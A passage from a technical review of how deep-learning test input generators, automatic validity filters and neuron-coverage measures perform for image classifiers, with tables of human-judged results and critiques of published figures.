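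Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad lost so many labels on house numbers because it doesn't keep its generative model within the range of values seen in training. Feature Perturbations does, and it kept 46% of labels there, compared with Sinvad's 9%. But it kept slightly fewer than Sinvad on MNIST, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The two tools also use different kinds of generative model.

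### Small changes or new images

On MNIST, DLFuzz changes the image least and is the most reliable tool. Nearly all of its failures were real errors, where a person would read a 5, for example, and the classifier did not. But its images are slightly damaged copies of existing ones, so they can show that a network is sensitive to a certain pattern of noise but reveal little about how it handles unfamiliar handwriting. The judges also weren't asked whether an image could occur in use, and, as with other adversarial inputs, such noise rarely does.

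The DeepJanus experiments give a rough idea of how much further a stroke-editing tool moves from a standard printed digit. For the better of two digit classifiers, the inputs DeepJanus found that caused failures were on average 10.6 units from the standard digit, measured by differences in pixel values, compared with 9.9 for DLFuzz. DeepJanus had to move further to make the better classifier fail than the worse one (10.6 against 10.3). DLFuzz showed no reliable difference between the two (9.9 against 10.0), so its distances are little help in judging which classifier is better.

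Sinvad and Feature Perturbations can generate images far from any seed, but on MNIST they failed to preserve more than 40% of labels. DeepJanus was best there at producing new shapes with the right label because it uses a good description of handwriting, and few other tasks have a comparable description of their inputs. Riccio and Tonella propose using a generative model to create new images, an automatic filter to remove invalid ones, and a pixel-changing tool to alter the rest until they cause failures. This would help with novelty and probably with labels, but the final images would again contain noise that is unlikely in use.

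Feature Perturbations produced new ImageNet images and kept every label, which seems to contradict this trade-off, but the result comes from only 20 images. A tool that kept the label 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 20. The answer options also named pizza, which may have led judges who were unsure about a distorted round object to agree with the label.

### The discarded images

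On MNIST, the judges agreed about validity for at least 93% of each tool's images, so discarding the disputed ones hardly affects the results. On house numbers, they agreed for only 68% to 76%. Discarding the disputed images there raises every tool's apparent success, because an image that one of two people can't recognise is a doubtful test. If all 100 images count, DeepXplore's share of real errors falls from 60% to 41%, and Sinvad's falls from 8% to 6%.

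Assuming instead that every disputed image was a real error gives upper limits. The share then ranges over 41–73% for DeepXplore, 35–62% for DLFuzz, 28–53% for Feature Perturbations, 6–32% for Sinvad, and 4–28% for DeepJanus. So DeepXplore did better than Sinvad and DeepJanus on these images whatever the disputed ones showed, but it may not have done better than DLFuzz. The true values are probably nearer the lower limits. On ImageNet, Sinvad's 60% validity is based on only ten images, because the judges disagreed about the other ten.

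Two judges could also agree that an image was valid but disagree about its digit, for example if one saw a 5 and the other a 6. It is therefore uncertain how many of the house-number images that lost their labels clearly showed another digit and how many were merely ambiguous.

A more serious gap is that the judges did not label the original house numbers for comparison. These photographs are small and blurry, and many include part of a neighbouring digit. DLFuzz, which makes slight changes, kept 99% of labels on MNIST but only 50% on SVHN. Either it altered the house numbers much more, or people already found some of the original photographs hard to read. If the originals were hard to read, the SVHN figures make all five tools look worse than they are. The differences between tools are still informative, since all five started from the same kind of photograph.

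### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

The five tools differ in both their search methods and how they make images, so the 2023 study can't show whether a better generative model would solve the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search method with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to an image step by step until only noise is left. It can then turn pure noise into a new image. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, which follows a written description of the desired image, and trained it further on each task.

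Their search starts with 25 slightly altered copies of a latent vector. It turns each one into an image and keeps the ten closest to failure, using the same measure as DeepHyperion. It then combines parts of their vectors and adds random noise to make replacements. If a round brings no improvement, it doubles the size of the changes. The search keeps every value within the range seen in training and stops at the first misprediction or after 250 rounds.

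The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. Each model started with 100 seeds per task, minus those the classifier got wrong. Two people again judged each image, with 364 participants in all. For ImageNet, the options now included the eight classes the classifier most often output for the task, which made the test harder than in 2023.

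The table gives the results for the larger of two starting step sizes. The first percentage is the share of failures that both judges found valid, and the second is the share of those valid failures that kept their label. The counts are real errors out of all failures. Images whose validity the judges disagreed on count as invalid here, so the validity figures are stricter than those of 2023.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
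|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74%, 49% (36 of 99) | 70%, 63% (42 of 96) | 40%, 34% (12 of 87) |
| SVHN | 39%, 31% (8 of 66) | 36%, 50% (15 of 83) | 23%, 18% (4 of 95) |
| CIFAR-10 | 31%, 33% (4 of 39) | 32%, 23% (5 of 69) | 62%, 69% (37 of 87) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100%, 64% (9 of 14) | 84%, 32% (23 of 85) | 94%, 56% (46 of 87) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80%, 75% (15 of 25) | 87%, 51% (44 of 99) | 100%, 86% (63 of 73) |

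Across all tasks and models, 363 of the 1,104 reported failures (33%) were real errors. With the smaller starting step, 271 of 715 (38%) were. Labels therefore still needed checking with better image generators, even though the GANs received the class to draw and the diffusion models received a description of it.

Diffusion models were clearly the best for CIFAR-10 and pizzas. (The paper says they kept up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but its table has 37 against 5, which is 32 more, not 32 times as many.) They did badly on digits, possibly because Stable Diffusion had learned from colour pictures and had to adapt to small grey ones. They may also have lost labels because the researchers set the model to follow its description less closely during the search than when making the seeds.

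Diffusion models are also slow. On MNIST, the diffusion model takes nearly a second per image and the VAE about a quarter of a millisecond. If images are made one at a time, finding a single failure in the average number of rounds takes about eleven minutes with the diffusion model and less than half a second with the VAE. The VAE's good percentages on teddy bears are less impressive than they look, since only 14 of its 100 seeds were usable.

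Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. That holds for most of the table, but the diffusion model's real errors on house numbers fell from 15 of 66 with the smaller step to 4 of 95 with the larger one. The two settings aren't quite comparable, because the search often ran out of time with smaller steps, so its failures come from the seeds where failures were easiest to find.

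The pizza results contrast with the perfect score of Feature Perturbations. This benchmark's GAN was BigGAN, the same design that Feature Perturbations used for pizzas in 2023, but only 51% of its valid images kept their label. Feature Perturbations alters the inside of the generator rather than the latent vector, which may change the images less. The classifier and the answer options also differed between the two studies.

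### A perfect score with black images

Without human judges, a generator can get the highest score by producing invalid images. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Sinvad and three other tools made a classifier fail. Sinvad scored 100% on ImageNet, while the others scored between 32% and 43%. But its VAE could not handle large photographs, and its output included plain black images. A classifier must still label a black image, and that label will almost never match the seed's, so the image counts as a failure.

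The researchers noticed the problem partly through a similarity score that compares each generated image with its original, where a lower score means a closer match. On ImageNet, Sinvad scored 0.94 and the others between 0.22 and 0.44. The researchers conclude that tools which cause more failures tend to produce less natural images. This pattern is clear on ImageNet but not on MNIST, where the tool with the most failures (99%) also had the best similarity score (0.12). The score also measures closeness to the original, so a natural digit in a new style would score badly.

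### Limiting the change

Some newer tools use StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts its random vector into a second vector *w*, whose effects on shape, texture and lighting are easier to separate. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry, which uses StyleGAN to generate seed images instead of starting from existing ones. Mimicry then mixes the vector of, for example, a 5 with that of a 6 until the classifier's prediction changes. The mixed image may no longer look like a 5, so its original label may be wrong.

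Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to reduce that risk by pulling each vector towards the average *w̄* of all vectors:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and ψ = 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average. Images near the average look more typical and vary less. Two people saw each failure with the name of its original class and said whether it was a valid example of that class, so the acceptance rate covers both validity and the label. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of 25 images without the adjustment and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, acceptance rose from 13 to 17 of 25, which could easily be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, they already accepted 23 of 25 without the adjustment.

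The adjustment made the accepted MNIST images less varied, and their diversity score fell from 0.194 to 0.152. A variant that weakens the adjustment for seeds that don't need it kept more variety (0.252) and found 15 acceptable failures from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 seeds with the fixed setting. The judges knew the intended class, which makes it easier to see in a doubtful image, so the acceptance rates may be too high for all the settings.

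*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that changes one image feature at a time and checks whether the correct label should change too. For a classifier that detects glasses, removing the glasses changes the correct label, but raising the eyebrows does not. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, determines whether each feature matters to the task. If it does, the model relabels the new images. If it doesn't, the images keep their old label, and a large drop in the classifier's confidence counts as a fault.

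This addresses lost labels directly, but its success is hard to judge because the paper gives no figures from human assessors for how many generated images were valid or kept their label. It reports that Detect's images resemble their originals more than Mimicry's do, with a structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42 on the glasses task, where 1 means identical. Similarity is weak evidence about labels here, since removing glasses changes little of a face but reverses the correct answer. When 69 people checked the vision-language model's decisions, agreement was high on image labels but lower on which features matter. Each decision about a feature is a majority vote over several examples, so a single image can still get the wrong label. For dog breeds, where such decisions take expert knowledge, the researchers switched the check off and counted any change in the classifier's answer as a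 failure.

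## Automatic filters for invalid inputs

Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to judge 1,080 generated images, which is too much work to repeat every time a developer runs a generator. A validator is a program that makes this judgment automatically, accepting each input as valid or rejecting it.

### How the filters work

SelfOracle and DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test. A VAE usually reconstructs images like those it was trained on better than other images, so both filters reject an image that the VAE reconstructs badly. They set the threshold for rejection differently.

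Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle as a way to warn a self-driving car of unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain at night. It measures the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and the rebuilt one. The developer fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors on ordinary images and chooses a false-alarm rate ε, the share of ordinary images the filter may reject. The threshold is

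θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε)

where *F*(*x*) is the probability of an error no larger than *x*. On one driving dataset, the fitted curve had shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a rate of 0.01% raises it to about 0.086. The calculation uses no invalid images, so it can't tell the developer how many of them will get through.

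Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its VAE outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel, from which the filter calculates how probable the original image is. Setting a threshold for this probability requires an anomaly set, a second dataset with images of the same size but unrelated content. For MNIST, the researchers used the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best F-measure, a score that drops if the filter either rejects digits or accepts clothes. Both kinds of error were below 1.5% at that threshold, but telling digits from clothes is much easier than telling them from digits distorted beyond recognition.

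*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepSVDD, which measures distance instead. A neural network turns each image *x* into a point φ(*x*), and training pulls the points for ordinary images towards a centre *c*. The filter rejects an image if the distance ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖ exceeds a chosen radius. A common setting allows up to 10% of the training images to fall outside this radius.

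A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge validity without being trained for the task. The developer writes a definition of validity, attaches the image and asks for a yes-or-no answer. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the open model LLaVA this way in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026). They left labelled examples out of the prompt because, in early trials, the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

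Their own filter, DeepNaqqal, learns from people's judgements. It starts from VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and replaces the last part with new layers that output "valid" or "invalid". Training changes only these new layers. The training examples are failures from the five generators of the 2023 study, labelled with the crowdworkers' verdicts. Because invalid images are scarce, the researchers added slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies until each generator had at least 100 training images of each kind it had produced. They kept a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassified it. They trained on 70% of the original images and tested on the rest.

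### What DAIV rejected

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check inputs that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic had generated for four MNIST and four SVHN classifiers. DeepConcolic adapts a software-testing method that combines symbolic analysis of a program with actual runs. DAIV rejected an average of 42% of the inputs, including all of those from DeepConcolic.

The rejection rates varied widely between classifiers. DAIV rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's inputs for three of the MNIST classifiers but less than 1% for the fourth. For DeepXplore's lighting changes, it rejected 94% and 63% for two classifiers and less than 1% for the other two. The rates also depended on the generative model used in the filter. When the researchers replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, the filter rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. In the 2023 study, people agreed with each other on 99 of DLFuzz's digits and accepted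 all of them.

The researchers also found that rejected inputs could inflate neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. In one small network with 52 neurons, the first 100 DeepXplore inputs that DAIV accepted activated 36 neurons (69%). Adding the first 100 it rejected raised the total to 42 (81%). A developer who aims for high coverage could therefore end up favouring inputs that the filter rejects.

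Across all classifiers, generators and the four coverage measures, the rejected inputs covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure overstates the effect because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted inputs. Without DeepConcolic, the share falls to 59% (38 of 64 comparisons), based on the published scores. The two groups also differed in size, and a larger group tends to activate more neurons.

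### Where people disagreed with the filters

Riccio and Tonella ran DAIV and SelfOracle on the images their crowdworkers had judged. On MNIST, DAIV accepted 35% of DeepXplore's images, while the crowdworkers accepted 81%. Among the 93 images on which the crowdworkers agreed, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones and accepted all 18 invalid ones, an accuracy of 11%.

The rejections occurred because every MNIST digit has a black background, so the VAE never learned to reconstruct a grey one. When DeepXplore brightens an image, the reconstruction gets worse over most of its area, although a person can still see the digit. The accepted invalid images may have been the almost completely white or black ones that DeepXplore sometimes produces, since a nearly uniform image should be easy to reconstruct.

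On ImageNet, both filters accepted every input, including four Sinvad images that people agreed showed no real object. ImageNet photographs are so varied that the VAE learned to reconstruct almost any mixture of edges, textures and colours. It therefore reconstructed Sinvad's images well, even though their familiar parts were arranged meaninglessly. DAIV's anomaly set of celebrity photographs didn't help because its scores overlapped heavily with those of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

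The table adds up the results for all the generators, again counting only images on which the judges agreed.

| Task and filter | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DAIV | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 | 67% | 96% |
| MNIST, SelfOracle | 0 of 19 | 60 of 459 | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN, DAIV | 40 of 70 | 78 of 296 | 70% | 81% |
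| SVHN, SelfOracle | 29 of 70 | 47 of 296 | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet, either filter | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 91% | 91% |

On MNIST, every digit SelfOracle rejected was valid. Its false-alarm rate was set to 0.01%, yet it rejected 13% of the valid digits, because the chosen rate only holds for images like those used to set the threshold, and these digits were different. The paper's two tables differ on DLFuzz's digits. In one, SelfOracle accepted 85% of them, and in the other it accepted all 99. The figures here follow the second table, and the first would make SelfOracle look worse.

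The results on house numbers look better, but SelfOracle's 29 correct rejections were all images from DeepJanus, whose black-and-white outlines look nothing like the photographs in SVHN. SelfOracle rejected 75 of DeepJanus's 76 images, including 46 that people could read. It rejected none of the 40 invalid images from the other four generators, while DAIV rejected ten of them.

### Accepting everything

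Riccio and Tonella describe the filters' average accuracy of 78% as a good match with human judgement. A filter that accepts everything scores 88% when averaged in the same way. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most generated images are valid, so a filter can score well without catching any invalid ones.

Readers need the same baseline to interpret DeepNaqqal's results. For MNIST and SVHN, Maryam and colleagues reused the 2023 images and verdicts, and their test sets kept the same proportions of valid images. For ImageNet, they generated 480 new images and had 96 people judge them, but the paper doesn't report how many were valid.

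That number can be estimated from the published accuracies. DAIV scored 100% on the ImageNet images from DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, which were all valid, 98.3% on DeepXplore's and 77.3% on Sinvad's. If DAIV again accepted every image, as it did in 2023, its scores are the shares of valid images. The filters' rounded accuracies are consistent with 20 invalid images among 88 from Sinvad, two among 119 from DeepXplore, and about 117 images from each of the other generators. A filter that accepted every image would then be right about 95% of the time.

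| Filter | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 96% | 81% | about 95% |
| DeepNaqqal | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 94% |
| DeepSVDD | 83% | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| DAIV | 68% | 70% | 95% |
| LLaVA | 67% | 61% | 87% |

DeepNaqqal was the only one of the seven filters to beat a baseline that accepts every input, and it did so on all three tasks. On MNIST, it led SelfOracle by nearly 15 points but the baseline by two. The test set had only about 143 images, six of them invalid, so two points is about three images.

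The paper gives no error rates for invalid images, but the accuracies limit how high those rates can be. In the worst case, all the filter's errors are invalid images it let through. If a share *q* of the images is invalid and the filter's accuracy is *a*, it then misses (1 − *a*)/*q* of the invalid images. DeepNaqqal must therefore have caught at least half of the invalid digits, about a quarter of the invalid house numbers and about a fifth of the invalid ImageNet images. The true figures could be much higher, but a filter with 96% accuracy on ImageNet could still miss most invalid images.

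DeepSVDD's 68% on ImageNet is odd because, in another experiment in the same paper, it scored at least 76% on each generator's ImageNet images. A random sample of the same images should not give a much lower figure, so the two experiments may have used different settings.

GPT-5.1's main weakness was noisy MNIST images. People had accepted all of DLFuzz's digits, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them. The written definition may have led it to reject grainy images, and a different prompt or a newer model could do better.

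### Generators missing from the training data

A developer would often want to filter the output of a new generator. To simulate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all the generators but one and tested it on the one left out. They also trained and tested it on single generators. The table compares the two approaches for the five cases with the most invalid images. In the "same generator" column, they used only 30% of each generator's images for testing.

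| Test images | Invalid | Accept everything | Trained on the same generator | Trained on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 18 of 93 | 81% | 98% | 84% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 30 of 76 | 61% | 94% | 74% |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 16 of 68 | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 14 of 75 | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | about 20 of 88 | 77% | 86% | 77% |

DeepNaqqal learned a lot from training on DeepXplore and DeepJanus images, but much of what it learned was specific to the generator. Across all the generators it had not seen, it averaged 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, compared with 95.9% and 80.9% for a baseline that accepts every image. On ImageNet, it averaged 92.9%, a percentage point below the baseline. Its score on Sinvad's ImageNet images matches the baseline, so it probably accepted them all.

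The cause may be the data more than the design. Of the 19 invalid MNIST images, 18 came from DeepXplore. With DeepXplore left out, DeepNaqqal had only one invalid digit and altered copies of it to learn from. With Sinvad left out on ImageNet, it had about two invalid images. On SVHN it had many more invalid examples, and it clearly beat the baseline on DeepXplore and DeepJanus but did worse on DLFuzz (85% against 96%) and Sinvad (83% against 91%).

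The shortage also weakens the evidence that DeepNaqqal needs few labels. With a tenth of the training data, its accuracy on MNIST fell by only 1.4 points, to 96.7%. But a tenth of that data is about 33 images, one or two of them invalid, and a filter that accepted every input would score 96%.

### Removing the unfamiliar

Developers use generators partly to get inputs that the test set lacks, ones that differ from those the classifier already handles. A filter that accepts only inputs resembling the training data will remove some of these. For example, DAIV and SelfOracle both rejected all 46 readable house numbers from DeepJanus.

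The coverage results have the same problem. DAIV rejected the inputs that raised coverage from 69% to 81% as invalid, but in the 2023 study people could read every rejected DeepXplore digit on which the judges agreed. Some of the supposedly inflated coverage may have come from valid but unfamiliar digits, which should raise coverage.

Dola and colleagues also added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for failures the filter would accept. This produced 5.6 times as many valid inputs for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. However, the same VAE was used both to guide the search and to count the valid inputs, so these figures show only that the search satisfied the filter. Confirming that the images were readable would have required people to check them.

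A good reason to filter by likeness is that nobody can guarantee a classifier's accuracy on data unlike the kind it learned from. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a filter in front of the deployed classifier to return an error for unfamiliar inputs. The classifier would never receive those inputs, so there would be little point in testing it on them. This works if the deployed system has such a filter. But with DAIV in front, a digit reader would refuse many legible digits on grey paper, and its users would count those refusals as failures. As the researchers acknowledge, the filter itself would need testing on a wider range of inputs.

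Both filters keep some useful inputs. They accepted all of DLFuzz's house-number images on which the judges agreed, so an image can resemble the training data closely enough to pass and still make the classifier fail.

Learning from human labels avoids part of the circularity, because people can read a digit that doesn't resemble the training set. DeepNaqqal accepted all of DLFuzz's noisy digits even when its training data included none of that generator's images. But it still depends on its training data, and can misjudge images with an unfamiliar kind of damage. Its labelled data also excludes images on which the judges disagreed, so the accuracies don't show how well it handles such images.

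### Valid images with the wrong label

Even a perfect validity filter would pass many false failures, because a 5 that has turned into a clear 1 is still a valid digit. Among the SVHN images on which the judges agreed, 114 of 366 (31%) were real errors. Removing all 70 invalid images would raise that share to only 39%, and on MNIST the share would rise from 76% to 79%. Lost labels, which none of the filters compared here checks for, were a bigger problem for these generators than invalid images.

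Comparing a new image with its original can help identify invalid inputs. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) present HiL-TV, which feeds 13 measures of similarity between the two images to a small classifier. When the classifier isn't confident, a person judges the images, and HiL-TV retrains the classifier on the answers. The classifier predicts whether the new image is an acceptable alteration of the original, which can depend on whether the label still applies as well as whether the image is valid.

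Validity can also cover realism. The researchers worked with a company that uses photographs to look for faults in power grids and adds artificial snow, rain and fog to test its models for other climates. One rejected image was so white that an expert couldn't have found a grid fault in it. In another, the snowflakes made no sense. DeepNaqqal's labels don't capture the problem with the snowflakes, because its judges only had to say what an image showed.

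HiL-TV's average accuracy was 97.0% on the company's images and a public dataset, with 96.7% of accepted images valid and 99.5% of valid images accepted. If these averages describe a typical run, about 77% of the images were valid and the filter rejected nearly 90% of the invalid ones. HiL-TV improves on accepting every image by much more than DeepNaqqal does, but it requires more human work. In the comparison with older filters, people had already labelled between 25% and 75% of the images. HiL-TV also needs an original image for comparison, so it is better suited to images with added snow than to images of digits that a generative model generates from scratch.

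## Testing tools that were judged on generated failures

A validator's accuracy depends on how well it agrees with people. Researchers need failures to judge other testing tools, and the source of those failures can change the conclusion. It changed the conclusions about neuron coverage, a score for test sets, and about supervisors, programs that raise an alarm when a model's output is probably wrong.

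### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. A test set that never runs a certain line can't reveal a bug in it, so testers try to raise coverage. Code coverage is little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. The developers of DeepXplore counted neurons instead. For a test set *T* and a network with neurons *N*, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input:

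NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : act(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

For example, a tiny network might receive two numbers between 0 and 1, the brightness *a* of the top half of an image and the brightness *b* of the bottom half. Its four neurons output *a* − *b*, *b* − *a*, *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − *a* − *b*, with negative results replaced by zero. The table shows four inputs added one at a time, with a threshold of 0.5.

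| Input added (*a*, *b*) | Neuron outputs | Neurons covered so far | Sections covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

The last column shows a finer measure, *k*-multisection coverage. It divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Here *k* is four, but researchers often use 1,000. Other variants count the neurons that an input pushes outside their training range.

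The second input does not increase neuron coverage, even if the network gets it wrong. Neither measure uses the correct label, so only experiments can show whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more errors.

### The evidence from adversarial inputs

Such experiments need test sets that cause many errors, but accurate models make few. Researchers therefore used adversarial attacks, which can produce a failure from almost any test image. They typically measured the coverage of a natural test set, added an equal number of adversarial inputs and measured again. Coverage rose, and they concluded that it reflects a test set's ability to reveal errors.

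The second set in that comparison is twice as large as the first, and a larger set can raise coverage even without adversarial images. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The first 5,000 test images reached 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary ones raised it to 64.5%.

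They then fixed the test set size at 1,000 inputs. For each of 29 combinations of dataset, network and attack, they built 500 test sets, each with a random share of adversarial inputs. If coverage tracks adversarial failures, sets with a larger share should score higher. The correlation between this share and plain neuron coverage never exceeded 0.34, and it was −0.86 for one driving network. For *k*-multisection coverage, the correlation was at least moderate (above 0.4) in one combination and negative in 13.

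Surprise coverage, which did better, measures how much the network's internal activity on each input differs from its activity on the training data, then counts how many different degrees of surprise the test set contains. One version had correlations of 0.91 or more on MNIST. But when the researchers lowered the cut-off for extreme inputs, which is meant to exclude irrelevant images, those correlations fell to between −0.23 and 0.08, probably because the most extreme inputs had produced most of the effect.

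### Dense adversarial inputs and sparse natural errors

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues had already tested coverage on natural inputs. They found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified.

Their explanation is that coverage measures divide the input space finely, and adversarial inputs exist almost everywhere in it, while the available natural inputs are sparse. A generator that searches for adversarial inputs will find them whichever sections it visits, so we can infer little about coverage from its success. Natural errors, by contrast, are easy to miss. A network with only 52 neurons has 52,000 sections at the usual setting, and a single input reaches at most 52 of them. A test set can therefore reach thousands of new sections without including any of the 20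 or so natural errors an accurate digit classifier makes. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarizes this explanation by saying that the measures may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors.

Trying to raise coverage can make tests worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that tests generated to raise coverage detected fewer defects, had less natural inputs and produced outputs more biased towards particular classes. Dola and colleagues found that inputs rejected by a filter can raise coverage. This is consistent with the 2020 result, although people could read many of the rejected inputs.

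### Counting causes instead of errors

The number of errors in a test set is a poor measure of what a developer can learn from it. Suppose a network misreads ten digits in one set, all of them 4s with an open top that it takes for 9s, and four digits in another set, each for a different reason. The developer would find four problems to fix in the second set and only one in the first.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tried to count faults, their term for the causes of failures. They tested five network designs on natural inputs from four datasets, in six pairings of design and dataset.

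| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Test errors | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.9% | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 82.9% | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

To estimate the faults, the researchers collected every error on the training and test sets. They used VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, to turn each misclassified image into 512 numbers describing its features, then added the correct label and the wrong one. They reduced the data to fewer dimensions, ran a clustering algorithm that treats each dense region as a group, and counted each group as one fault. They dropped isolated errors, which made up between 3% and 9% of the test errors, so rare causes don't appear in the totals.

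They checked the groups by retraining the two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of a network's ten largest groups, they added 85% of the group's images to the original training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. By definition, the original network had gotten all of these images wrong. The retrained ResNet20 got 69% of them right on average, compared with 30% of the images in other groups. The figures for the 12-layer network were 67% and 28%.

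This is reasonable evidence that the groups are meaningful, but it doesn't show that each has a single cause. The labels helped to form the groups, so a group may consist largely of cats that the network called dogs. Retraining on more cats of that kind could correct the rest of the group even if the original mistakes had several causes. The network may also have already seen some of the held-back images. Of the ResNet20 errors, 2,191 came from the training set and 1,384 from the test set, and the researchers reused the training set for retraining. Any overlap probably raised both figures, so the gap between them is still informative.

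### Geometric diversity

The researchers compared coverage with geometric diversity, which measures how much the images in a test set differ. VGG16 again describes each image by a row of numbers, and the rows form a matrix *V*. The diversity score is

*G* = det(*V V*ᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose rows have length one and a similarity of *c* (the cosine of the angle between them), the score is 1 − *c*². It is 1 if the rows are perpendicular, 0.19 if *c* is 0.9, and 0 if the images are identical. Calculating it requires neither labels nor access to the network under test.

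For each pairing, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images and checked whether sets with higher scores contained more faults, which gave 30 comparisons per measure. The correlation was positive and significant in all 30 comparisons for geometric diversity, five for *K*-multisection coverage, two for plain neuron coverage and none for one version of surprise coverage. Across the seven coverage measures, 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant, compared with about five expected by chance.

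When Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted errors instead of faults in preliminary experiments, they found no significant correlation for either coverage or diversity. The favourable result for diversity therefore depends on how they grouped the errors. Both the groups and the diversity score use VGG16 features, so a set of images with widely varied features should include images from more groups for that reason alone. The researchers tested for this in two of the pairings by clustering all the test images, including those the network got right. Sets that included images from more of these clusters did not contain more faults. This makes the shared features a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because the error groups also used the labels. Grouping the errors with a different feature extractor would be a stronger test.

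The effect is also modest, which makes the 30 out of 30 surprising. For the two MNIST networks, the Fashion-MNIST network and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correlations with diversity range from 0.25 to 0.39 and average 0.31. If the true correlation were 0.31, a comparison of 60 test sets would reach significance only about two thirds of the time. The 20 values also vary much less than expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of the 0.12 or so that samples of this size should give. The correlations for coverage in the same four pairings range from −0.30 to 0.36. The result needs independent replication before developers rely on it.

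The study had enough natural errors because its networks were poor. By comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 on MNIST to 98.7% accuracy, which leaves about 132 test errors, compared with 1,215 in this study. The study is better evidence about natural errors than any experiment with adversarial inputs, but it doesn't show that diversity would find the last 20 errors of a good classifier.

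### Coverage of input properties

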